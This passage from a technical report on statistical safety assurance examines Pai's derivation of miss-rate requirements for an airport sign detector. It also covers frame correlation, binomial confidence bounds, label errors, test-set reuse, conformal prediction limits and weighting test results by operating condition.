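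Pai gives 0.0002 as both "per flight" and "per taxi operation". This report applies it to each sign, because dividing by two makes sense only if the result is per sign, and the rest of the derivation concerns one sign. If 0.0002 had to cover a taxi operation with two signs, the figure for each sign would be only 0.0001.

False alarms have a different demand rate from missed detections because they can occur whenever the aircraft is taxiing, not only when a sign is present. The component has 12 images in which to confirm a sign, and the published parameters imply that these span about 1.2 seconds. The system must work from 85 metres. At 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s², which leaves 19 metres for detection.

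Suppose, with invented figures, that the network reports a sign in 5% of images that contain none, independently from one image to the next. The probability of at least six false detections in 12 images is about 0.000011. Ten minutes of taxiing contain 500 separate periods of 1.2 seconds, so the expected number of false alarms is about 0.0056, which is 28 times the figure allowed for missing a sign. If five detections were enough to confirm a sign, the expected number of false alarms would rise to about 0.09. Loosening the confirmation rule to catch more signs therefore increases false alarms, which the missed-sign calculation doesn't include.

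### From missed signs to missed images

Pai starts from the objective that the component's probability of failing to confirm a sign must be below 0.0002, and uses it to find how often the network may miss a sign in a single image. The component confirms a sign if at least six of the 12 images contain a detection, in any order, so it fails to confirm a sign when the network misses it in at least seven images.

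Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. Pai assumes that p is the same for all 12 images and that the results are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that a miss in one image doesn't make a miss in another more or less likely. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution, and

$$\Pr(\text{sign not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

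Each term is the probability of exactly i misses. The factor $\binom{12}{i}$ is the number of ways to place i misses among 12 images, and the remaining factors give the probability of any one such arrangement. For p = 0.1, the term for seven misses is

$$792 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.0000468$$

The terms for eight to 12 misses add about 0.0000034, so the total is 0.00005, a quarter of the objective. A network that misses one image in ten would miss one sign in 20,000. The confirmation rule works like the voting gate in an ordinary fault tree, with the 12 images in place of redundant components.

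The objective is met exactly at p ≈ 0.124. Pai uses this value as the limit on the network's true error and sets a stricter limit of 0.1 on the error in testing. The testing limit is equivalent to a recall of at least 0.9, where recall is the share of signs that the network detects.

The limit depends strongly on how many detections the rule requires for confirmation. Solving the same equation gives p ≈ 0.083 for seven detections and p ≈ 0.172 for five. Pai reads a similar range, about 0.087 to 0.177, from a graph. The developers could therefore meet the same objective with a worse network by requiring fewer detections, if they could accept the extra false alarms.

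Pai also derives a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for the 12 images. It is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12:

$$\frac{1.2 + 1.04}{12} \approx 0.187$$

The ratio is less useful as a requirement. If engineers applied it to each group of 12 images, two misses would pass and three would fail, although the rule still confirms a sign with six misses. A network with p = 0.1 and independent misses would violate the requirement in about 11% of groups while easily meeting the safety objective.

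Dmitriev and colleagues had allowed p up to 0.19, with confirmation at five detections. Pai reports that they used a Poisson distribution, which describes counts with no fixed maximum, and gave limited justification for it, though they acknowledged that a binomial distribution is more precise. The choice of distribution doesn't explain the looser limit, because a Poisson distribution with the same average puts more probability on high counts, and even allows more than 12 misses in 12 images. Applied directly to the number of misses, it would give a limit of about 0.128 for their confirmation rule, compared with 0.172 for the binomial.

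Most of the difference between 0.124 and 0.19 comes from requiring five detections instead of six. With five detections and p = 0.19, the binomial probability of missing a sign is 0.0004, which equals the objective for a whole flight before it is divided by two signs. The match may be a coincidence, but a reader who treated 0.19 as meeting the per-sign objective would accept a detector that misses twice as many signs as allowed.

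### When the images fail together

All of these limits depend on misses being independent, which is hard to believe here. The 12 images cover about 1.2 seconds, during which the aircraft moves 19 metres towards the same sign in the same light. If snow covers half the sign in the first image, it will still be there in the twelfth.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, describes two ways in which an error in one frame may relate to the next. The network may have an isolated weak point, where changing a single pixel would correct the answer. An error in the next frame is then no more likely than usual, because that frame is slightly different. Or the network may be working in conditions for which it had little training data, or in which the task is inherently harder, and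 errors then occur in several frames in a row. Cima and colleagues want developers to look for conditions in which the network is weak in this second way, since good average performance can hide them.

Salay and colleagues likewise vary the formula that links frames to encounters according to the conditions. They treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, because the pattern of drops keeps changing. Errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car aren't independent, because the surface is still there in the next frame.

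Yuhas and Easwaran assume independence over time, though they say it is "not strictly true in practice". They justify this by saying that a feedforward network doesn't use earlier results to calculate the next one. That removes one source of dependence, but the similarity between consecutive images is a larger one. A network without memory will still miss the sign 12 times if it gets 12 nearly identical images that it can't handle.

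Two hypothetical detectors that both miss 10% of test images show how large the effect can be. One misses images independently of each other and fails to confirm one sign in 20,000. The other detects 90% of signs in every image of them and the remaining 10% in none, so it fails to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the objective. Both would get the same result in a test report that gave only the share of missed images.

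Real detectors will mostly fall somewhere in between, and a beta-binomial model is a simple way to represent that. The model gives each approach to a sign its own miss probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Within an approach, the 12 results are independent. Some approaches are therefore easy and others hard, and the probability of exactly i misses is

$$\Pr(M = i) = \binom{12}{i} \frac{B(i+a,\; 12-i+b)}{B(a,b)}$$

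where B is the beta function. The average miss probability is $a/(a+b)$, and the correlation between any two images in an approach is $1/(a+b+1)$. Setting a = 0.9 and b = 8.1 gives an average of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.1. Keeping the average at 0.1 and changing only the correlation gives these results:

| Correlation between images | Probability of seven or more misses | Multiple of the objective |
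| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.00018 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.0081 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0.073 | 360 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

These correlations are illustrative and were not measured on any detector. Still, a correlation only slightly above 0.01 is enough to violate the objective, and images taken a tenth of a second apart could easily be more correlated than that. If the correlation were 0.1, the network could miss only about 0.9% of images, instead of 12.4%, and still meet the objective.

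Some patterns of misses are worse than complete agreement between the images. Suppose a network misses 10% of all images, with exactly seven misses in 17% of approaches and none in the rest. It would fail to confirm 17% of signs, compared with 10% under complete agreement, because seven misses are enough to prevent confirmation and any more in the same approach make no difference. To guarantee the objective for every pattern of misses, the limit would have to be 7 × 0.0002 / 12, or about 0.00012 per image, which is roughly 1,000 times stricter than 0.124. Such a strict limit would be an undesirable design target, but it shows how much of Pai's allowance comes from the independence assumption.

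The effect is larger for the stopped car. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability of missing the car in all 14 frames of a particular run would be $10^{-14}$. If all 14 frames succeeded or failed together, the probability would be 0.1. An analyst who multiplies the frame probabilities can therefore be wrong by a factor of $10^{13}$.

### Setting a requirement and checking it

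Pai assumes independence only to set the requirements, so engineers must check them on realistic sequences of images, with the correlations left in. Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between the best case, in which the network always detects the sign, and the worst case, in which it always misses it. Pai therefore treats requirements derived from random behaviour as the tolerable worst case.

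It is sensible to set a requirement separately from checking it, because designers need a target before they have a network to test, and 0.1 per image is a reasonable starting point. The argument about the tolerable worst case is weaker. If random behaviour lies between perfect detection and consistent failure, some behaviour is worse than random, and a limit on the average miss rate doesn't exclude it. The hypothetical detector that misses one sign in ten, in every image of that sign, meets the limit of 0.1 per image but fails the safety objective by a factor of 500.

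A detector can also be safe enough without meeting the limit. Suppose another network misses the sign in the first five images of every approach, when the sign is smallest, and detects it in the remaining seven. It misses 42% of images, more than four times the limit, but still confirms every sign.

Pai's first requirement, which limits the probability of failing to confirm a sign, still applies. Pai asks engineers to check it along with the per-image requirements, so a team that followed the full method would catch the bad detector, but a team that checked only recall would miss it.

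Engineers can check that requirement by playing recordings of complete approaches through the pre-processing, the network and the confirmation rule, and noting whether the component confirmed each sign in time. Each approach counts as a single success or failure. Engineers don't need to model the correlation between its images, because the result already includes its effect. They can still use individual images to find out why an approach failed.

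Approaches can still be correlated with each other. If a test aircraft passes the same sign 50 times on one sunny afternoon, the test produces 50 results but little evidence about other signs or weather. The number of independent approaches limits how small a failure probability the test can support, regardless of how many images each approach contains.

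## Using held-out test error as the estimate

Suppose engineers run the sign detector on recordings of 1,000 approaches, and it fails to confirm 50 of the signs. The held-out test error is 0.05. An analyst can reasonably enter this in the fault tree as the probability of failure on demand if the approaches are independent and randomly sampled from the operational profile, the labels are correct, and nobody used the test set to choose the network. The test items must also be whole approaches, not single images.

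Real products violate these conditions. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit scheme from the certification body TÜV AUSTRIA that requires a statistical definition of the system's domain of use and a test on independent samples from that domain. The paper reports that common pitfalls in applying the scheme included data leakage (test data getting into development) and inadequate domain definitions.

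### How much a clean test can show

Even if every condition holds, chance affects the count. The exact binomial method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, allows for this. If the component failed on k of n demands, the 95% upper limit $p_U$ is the failure probability at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p_U^i (1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

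For 50 failures in 1,000 test cases, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is 0.063. Limits calculated this way fall below the true failure probability in at most 5% of tests.

A common shortcut replaces the binomial distribution with a normal one and puts the 95% interval at $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}/n}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the measured error. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses it for large samples. The shortcut works well enough with 50 failures, but with none the interval has zero width, which implies that the component never fails. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control policies learned by trial and error, rejects the shortcut for this reason and uses the exact binomial interval. If a detector's true failure probability is 0.0002 and engineers test it on 5,000 approaches, the shortcut's 95% interval contains the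 true value only about 63% of the time.

With no failures, the exact formula reduces to $(1-p_U)^n = 0.05$, so the number of failure-free demands needed to support a claim of p is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Supporting a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 demands. The sign detector's objective of 0.0002 requires 14,978 encounters, close to the 15,000 from the rule of thumb.

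A test that allows no failures rejects many good components. A detector with a true failure probability of 0.0001 is twice as good as the objective requires, yet it has a 78% chance of missing at least one sign in 14,978. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* therefore fixes two risks before testing starts: the risk of accepting a component that is too unreliable and the risk of rejecting one that is good enough. With these risks at 5% and 10%, and a detector expected to be twice as good as required, the test needs about 127,500 encounters and allows up to 17 failures. Engineers have to choose the plan in advance, because starting with 14,978 encounters and extending the test whenever a failure turns up gives a bad detector extra chances to pass.

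The safety integrity bands of IEC 61508 give an idea of what test sets of different sizes can establish. These are the numbers of independent demands needed for 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below the upper end of each band:

| Level | Upper end of band | Demands with no failure | Demands with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
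| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

A few hundred independent encounters can thus support a failure probability in the SIL 2 range. SIL 3 requires a large test campaign, and SIL 4 is out of reach for most developers who have to record real encounters. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which concerns when a simple model can replace a complex one, reaches the more optimistic conclusion that even modest data sets give meaningful guarantees. However, its tolerance for unsafe choices is 0.2, which takes only 11 failure-free cases to support at 90% confidence. The sign detector would need 11,512 at the same confidence.

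These low-demand bands are only a rough comparison for a component that meets signs on every flight. In the hourly bands, even the loosest limit, $10^{-5}$ for SIL 1, takes about 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate. Comparing a number with a band can be misleading if the units are ignored. The sign detector's objective of 0.0002 per sign falls numerically within SIL 3, but the same objective expressed per flight hour, 0.0001, is ten times too high for SIL 1.

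### Why 26,393 images are not 26,393 samples

Pai calculates a sample size for the network's miss rate on single images. The limit on the true rate is 0.124 and the limit in testing is 0.1, so there is a gap of 0.024 between them. Pai takes half of this, 0.012, as the tolerance ε, and allows a probability δ of 0.001 that the measured rate is further than ε from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average of independent values can stray from its expected value, then gives the number of samples:

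$$\eta \geq \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2} \ln\left(\frac{2}{\delta}\right) = \frac{\ln 2000}{2 \times 0.012^2} \approx 26{,}393$$

If a network misses 10% of 26,393 independent and representative images, an engineer can be very confident that its true miss rate is below 11.2%. Like any per-image miss rate, this rate doesn't measure how often the component fails to confirm a sign.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1, so its bound must cover the most variable case, in which half the answers are wrong. Pai acknowledges that the result is pessimistic and mentions the normal approximation as an alternative. That approximation would be adequate at a miss rate near 0.1, where the exact binomial method needs a little over 7,000 images for the same assurance. The difference between Hoeffding's inequality and the exact method is much larger for rare failures. To show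 at 95% confidence that a failure-free detector meets the objective of 0.0002 per sign, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 37 million encounters, while the exact method requires 14,978.

The larger problem is that developers collect images as video. Suppose the 26,393 images come from 300 approaches, or about 88 images from each, which is roughly nine seconds of video. Images from one approach are correlated. If ρ is the correlation between the results for any two images of an approach and m is the number of images in it, the data are worth only

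$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. Statisticians call this the effective sample size.

| Correlation within an approach | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 26,393 |
| 0.01 | 14,100 |
| 0.1 | 2,700 |
| 0.5 | 590 |
| 1 | 300 |

If the developers recorded which approach each image belongs to, they can easily detect the correlation by calculating the miss rate for each approach and looking at the spread. With an average miss rate of 0.1 and independent images, the standard deviation between approaches would be about 0.03. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation would be about 0.10. An analyst who receives only the total number of images and misses can't make this check and should ask for the results by approach.

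Hoeffding's inequality can also be applied without estimating ρ, by treating the miss rate on each of the 300 approaches as one sample. These rates lie between 0 and 1, and they are independent if the approaches are. With 300 samples instead of 26,393, the tolerance grows from 0.012 to 0.113, so a measured miss rate of 0.1 would be compatible with a true rate of 0.21, far above Pai's limit. Pai asks for independent samples, so counting video frames toward the 26,393 would misapply the paper.

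If the component confirmed the sign in all 300 approaches, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of the failure event in the fault tree is 0.01, which is 50 times the objective.

Simulation can supply more encounters. *CORE-RL* resets its simulator to a fresh random state before each episode. This makes the episodes independent, but the bound then applies to the simulated world. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists the difference between simulated and real data as one of three causes of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data used in development and the data a system receives later.

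### Sampling from the wrong conditions

Another cause on that list is a gap in the data, such as too few signs in snow, which can affect both the training and test sets. The remaining cause is a change in how common the hard cases are. Training reduces average error, so it tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to gain accuracy on common ones, and the error rate rises when the rare cases become common. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital serving veterans or rural patients.

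An analyst can find some of these mismatches by comparing the shares of test encounters by airport, weather and time of day with the same shares in operating records. Engineers can also train a second classifier to tell test images from images recorded in service. If it does much better than chance, the two sets differ in some way, though not necessarily in a way that affects the detector. Re-weighting the results can correct the estimate when every condition is present but in the wrong proportions, but not when a condition has no test data.

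The size of the effect depends on the network and the change in conditions, so there is no general correction factor. The effect can easily exceed the statistical uncertainty. In the invented example of two airports, a very large test at airport B would have produced a narrow interval around 0.03, although the correct value for airport A was 0.10.

Engineers cannot remove all of this uncertainty before deployment. The National Academies point out that an estimate of how well a system recognises unfamiliar objects assumes that the unfamiliar objects in the test represent those it will meet later, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance. A 95% confidence limit accounts only for random sampling error, not for the chance that the engineers sampled from the wrong population.

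### Wrong labels

Test error measures how often the network disagrees with the labels, some of which are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten widely used test sets, using an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and people to check them, and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on these benchmarks. That is reassuring when choosing between models, but a fault tree requires the error rate itself.

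Wrong labels can raise or lower the measured rate. Suppose a network misses 10% of real signs, and 3.3% of the images labelled as containing a sign contain none. If the network correctly reports no sign in those images, each counts as a miss, and the measured rate rises from 0.10 to about 0.13. The network would then appear to exceed Pai's limit of 0.124, although its true rate is below that limit.

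The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 images contain a sign and the network misses 100 of them, but the annotators also overlooked 30 of those 100 because snow covered most of the sign. Those 30 images are labeled "no sign" and drop out of the calculation, so the measured miss rate is 70 out of 970, or 0.072, instead of 0.1. People and networks often find the same images hard, so this kind of error is unlikely to cancel out.

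Rechecking labels only where the network disagrees with them finds label errors that wrongly count against the network, but misses those that hide its failures. Engineers also need to check a sample in which the network and the label agree that there is no sign, preferably against airport maps, which don't depend on what was visible in the picture. For a claimed failure probability of 0.0002, labels that miss a sign in just one approach in 5,000 could hide as many failures as the objective allows.

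### Reused and duplicated test data

Test error also becomes a less reliable estimate when developers use the test set to make choices. Suppose a team trains 100 versions of a network, each with a true miss rate of 0.1, and compares them on the same 1,000 independent images. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the lowest measured miss rate will be about 0.076 by chance. The team ships that version and reports 0.076, although the miss rate in use will still be 0.1.

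Selection does more damage to claims based on failure-free tests. A network that fails on one encounter in 200 has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without a failure. Among 100 such networks, again with unrelated errors, there is a 49% chance that at least one has no failures. The zero-failure bound would support a claim of 0.003 for that network, although its true failure probability is 0.005. Versions of one network usually make similar errors, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

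If the team fixes its list of candidates before looking at the test results, it can correct for the selection by using more test data. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the team must divide δ by K when there are K candidates. With 100 candidates, Pai's sample size rises from 26,393 to 42,383. This correction fails if developers look at the errors, adjust the network and test again, because the number of networks they might have produced is then unknown.

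For the same reason, the formula can't determine the size of a training set, although Pai suggests using it for both training and test sets. The 26,393 applies only to the test set because the formula assumes that the network was fixed independently of the data, whereas training searches a vast number of possible networks for one that fits the data.

The most reliable protection against reuse of the test set is a second test set that the developers never see. The National Academies want a separate team to collect the verification data under its own requirements. If both sets come from the same conditions and the network does noticeably worse on the second, reuse of the first is a likely explanation. If the network fails on the second set and the developers retrain it to fix those errors, that set becomes development data and no longer offers this protection.

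Near-copies of training images in the test set can make the test error too low, even if nobody used that set for tuning. This can easily happen by accident with video. If developers shuffle all their frames and hold out a random 20%, about 96% of the test frames will have an immediate neighbour in the training set, and neighbouring frames are usually almost identical. In a milder case, suppose a fifth of the test images have near-copies in the training data and the network gets all of those right. If its miss rate on new images is 0.1, the test will give 0.08.

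To avoid this, engineers should split the data by approach, or better, by sign and airport, so that no sign appears in both the training and test sets. Searching for near-identical images across the two sets will find many accidental copies. Engineers can also calculate the error separately for test images that closely resemble a training image and for those that don't. If the network does well only on the first group, the overall score mostly measures memorization.

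### What conformal bounds guarantee

Conformal prediction is another way to get a statistical guarantee from labelled data. The network returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and engineers use calibration data to choose the threshold for including an answer. On average, the sets will then contain the correct answer at least as often as the engineers specified. The inputs can follow any distribution, but the calibration data and the future data must come from the same one. *Quantifying Lower Reliability Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* (Scheerer, Take and Klamroth, 2024) uses conformal prediction to derive lower bounds on a network's reliability.

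A guarantee that a set of answers contains the correct one doesn't automatically apply to single answers, so subtracting a lower bound on the sets' reliability from 1 may not give the upper bound on failure probability that an analyst needs. For the sign detector, the set "sign or no sign" always contains the correct answer, but the braking controller can't act on it.

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, use a calibration set of two cases to show that a conformal prediction of "safe" doesn't necessarily bound the failure probability. Suppose a system fails half the time, and the predicted set must contain at least 60% of future outcomes. With the settings in their example, the set is "safe or unsafe" if both calibration cases failed and "safe" otherwise. The theorem guarantees that the 60% requirement will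 be met with a probability of at least 0.4², or 0.16. The actual probability is 0.25, so the guarantee holds, but only because the set is sometimes the uninformative "safe or unsafe". If only one calibration case failed, the prediction is "safe", and an engineer who concluded that the failure probability was at most 0.4 would be wrong, because it is 0.5.

Coppola and Mazo found this misreading in three earlier papers on the safety of control systems and recommend the exact binomial interval instead. They leave open whether another form of conformal prediction could serve the same purpose. An analyst who gets a conformal reliability bound should therefore check whether it bounds the failure probability of the answer the system acts on.

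Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, tune a warning system to miss at most a share ε of unsafe situations, using as few as 1/ε data points. For ε = 0.0002 that would be 5,000, a third of what the zero-failure bound requires. The method needs less data because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn, but the analyst has one system, tuned on one set. In the exact binomial calculation, 5,000 failure-free encounters support a failure probability of at most 0.0002 with only 63% confidence.

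In experiments reported in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), conformal failure predictors met the safety level on average, but many individual predictors didn't. *MiRD* (2026), which covers a method for question-answering systems, acknowledges that its bound on the average failure rate isn't a high-confidence upper limit of the Clopper–Pearson kind. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory* (2025) questions whether guarantees from small calibration sets mean much in practice, even though the theory allows sets of any size.

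Tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, have also been discouraging. *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?* (2023) found that conformal prediction with leading models of the time did not provide the guarantees that safety-critical uses would require. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures* (2023) calibrated the method on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested it on altered versions of the collection. The prediction sets contained the right answer less often than the target rate on every altered version.

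More recent work has extended the approach to language models. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, asks a system the same question several times and uses the agreement among its answers to calculate a "reliability level" for a given task. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, has a reliability level of 94.6% on a set of school mathematics problems. Mouzouni distinguishes this level from accuracy, so an analyst can't enter the remaining 5.4% in a fault tree as a failure probability. The labelled answers used for calibration would be more useful for that. If they are a fair sample of the system's use and weren't used to tune it, the analyst can count the wrong final answers and calculate the exact binomial limit.

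## Testing by operating condition and operational profile

Held-out test error is an average over whatever mix of conditions the developers recorded. To get a figure for a different mix, engineers can test each condition separately. They divide the ODD into conditions such as clear daylight, rain and snow, estimate each condition's share of demands, measure the failure rate within each, and add up the rates in proportion to use:

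$$p = \sum_c \pi_c \, p_c$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of demands that fall in condition c, $p_c$ is the probability of failure given that condition, and p is the pooled probability of failure.

### Weighting the results by use

Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers test the complete sign detector on 3,050 approaches and deliberately include many difficult ones. Airports A and B have the same operational profiles as in the earlier example.

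| Condition | Approaches tested | Signs not confirmed | Failure probability | Share at A | Share at B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear daylight | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Rain | 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Low sun | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Snow on the sign | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The raw test error rate is 63 out of 3,050, or 0.021. Weighting the results by how often each operating condition occurs gives a failure probability of 0.0090 at airport A and 0.0045 at airport B. All three figures come from the same network and test results. At airport A, approaches in low sun or snow are a tenth of the total but account for about nine-tenths of the failures.

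It therefore makes sense to test difficult conditions more often than they occur. For a fixed number of tests, the weighted estimate is most precise if the number in each condition is proportional to $\pi_c\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)}$. At airport A, about 15% of the tests should involve snow, although only 2% of approaches do. To plan this, engineers need rough estimates of the failure rates, which they can get from a small pilot test.

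The reliability of real models can depend just as strongly on the mix. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) varies the assumed shares of two reading-comprehension test sets. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other, so its reliability could be anywhere between those figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliability changed much less because its scores on the two sets were closer. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that the assumed shares were illustrative and nobody had measured them in use.

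Estimating the shares accurately takes work. Weather records give hours of snow, but the formula uses the share of sign approaches that happen in snow, and an airport may handle fewer flights when it snows. Records also tend to describe one attribute at a time. If 10% of approaches are in rain and 40% are in the dark, the share in both could be anything from 0 to 10%. It would be 4% if rain and darkness were independent, but weather and time of day are often related. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes that engineers specify how often each attribute occurs and describe the dependencies as functions, from which software calculates the joint probabilities.

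A small usage log leaves the shares uncertain too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language models, handles this with an imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each share instead of a single value. If $m_c$ of M logged demands fall in condition c and the prior has total weight s, the range is

$$\frac{m_c}{M+s} \le \pi_c \le \frac{m_c+s}{M+s}$$

With s = 2, one snowy approach in a log of 100 gives snow a share between about 0.01 and 0.03. In the table above, snow would contribute between 0.002 and 0.006 to the pooled probability.

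If the share of each condition is unknown, the analyst can still use the result from the worst condition. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, note that a limit met in every condition is met under any mix of them, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. This holds only if the inputs within each condition resemble those in the test. In nuScenes, one of the driving datasets they used, the label "rain" doesn't give the intensity, so re-weighting can't correct for a city with heavier rain. The label also doesn't separate falling rain from a wet road, and the rain recordings come from different places and traffic than the dry ones.

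### What an average over road images hides

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) apply the weighted sum to data that a network collects in the field. The network could run in shadow mode, where it processes real inputs but doesn't control anything. Each outcome would update the estimate for the condition in which it occurred. For their experiment, they trained YOLOv12, an object detector, on the BDD100K collection of road images. They sorted the collection's validation images by weather and time of day and counted how many of the labelled people the detector found.

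| Condition | People labelled | People found | Share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All conditions | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

Fog at dawn or dusk accounts for fewer than one in 1,000 of the people, so it hardly affects the average.

CUBICS uses subjective logic, a calculus that divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, the uncertainty is

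$$u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

where W is a prior weight, set to 2 here. The 22 people in fog give an uncertainty of 0.083, and all 24,650 people together give 0.000081. When Herd and colleagues kept the conditions separate and combined them by their frequency in the dataset, the average stayed at 65%, but its uncertainty rose to 0.00174, about 21 times the pooled value.

By the formula, an uncertainty of 0.00174 corresponds to about 1,150 observations, which widens the 95% margin of error from 0.6 to about 2.7 percentage points, much less than a factor of 21. Even this increase comes from the rules of subjective logic, not from the data. The shares came from the same images as the detection counts, so the weighted and pooled averages are the same number, and ordinary statistics would give them the same margin of error. The breakdown by condition is the more useful result, and an analyst shouldn't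 multiply other intervals by 21.

The detector found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues place this among the conditions where recall appears adequate but needs more testing, which is strange given that result. The exact binomial method gives a 95% interval for recall of 8% to 45%, entirely below the overall 65%. If the 22 people are independent observations, the detector is clearly worse in these conditions. They might not be independent, since a handful of foggy images could contain all of them.

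None of these figures is a probability of hitting somebody. The experiment counts every labelled person in single images, so missing a distant pedestrian behind a parked van counts as much as missing one directly in front of the car, though Herd and colleagues acknowledge that these misses are not equally dangerous. The counts also don't show whether the detector would have found the person a few frames later. To get the probability of a basic event from such data, engineers would have to count the encounters in which a miss matters and group them by operating condition.

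### When the condition itself is uncertain

A vehicle's operating condition may be uncertain, so CUBICS splits each outcome between the possible conditions. If the vehicle estimates an 80% probability that it is raining and the detector misses a person, CUBICS counts 0.8 of a failure under rain and 0.2 under dry weather.

Splitting each count between weather conditions according to the vehicle's confidence in its weather label makes the estimated miss rates too similar, even when that confidence is accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that rain and dry weather are equally common and the network misses 50% of people in rain and 10% in dry weather. If the label always has 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, the estimates converge on 37% for rain and 23% for dry weather. The average is still correct at 30%, but the estimate for rain is much too low. Where the condition matters,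 engineers should check the weather label for a sample of the recordings.

Mislabelling the operating condition distorts estimates more for conditions with few data. When Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-daytime results into other conditions, the estimates for those conditions improved misleadingly, especially where data were scarce. On their counts, mislabelling 1% of the clear-daytime people as fog at dawn or dusk would raise the share of people found in that condition from 23% to about 51%. They conclude that such errors mostly make the conditions look more alike and don't create false precision. That seems too generous, because by their own formula the 42 added people would cut the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.03, making the inflated estimate look more precise too.

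### Dividing the input space into small cells

Weather and lighting are coarse conditions, and some images within each condition are much harder than others. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues instead divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell and how often the network errs there, then calculate the same weighted sum.

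Their simplest example classifies points in a square into two classes. They proceed in four steps:

1. They estimate from the data how far apart points of different classes are, and make the cells small enough that all points in a cell should have the same correct label. This gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.
2. They estimate each cell's share of use by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every recorded point and adds the bumps up.
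3. They draw random points within each cell, run the network on them and count the errors.
4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its share of use and add the results.

The ordinary test error was 0.018. The cells' error rates averaged 0.0030 without weights and 0.0049 with them. Weighting raised the average because most errors happen near the boundary between the classes, where the points are also densest.

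Images have too many dimensions for their input space to be divided into cells directly. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, are only 28 × 28 pixels, but dividing each pixel's range in two would produce about $10^{236}$ cells. Zhao and colleagues used a second network to compress each image to eight or 16 numbers and divided that smaller space instead. They then tested only the most heavily used cells, drawing images from each and adding small random changes to their pixels.

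| Dataset | Cells tested | Ordinary test error | Cell-based estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 170,000 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 23,000 | 0.085 | 0.234 |

At 6.7 seconds per cell, the CIFAR10 test would take about 43 hours if run one cell at a time.

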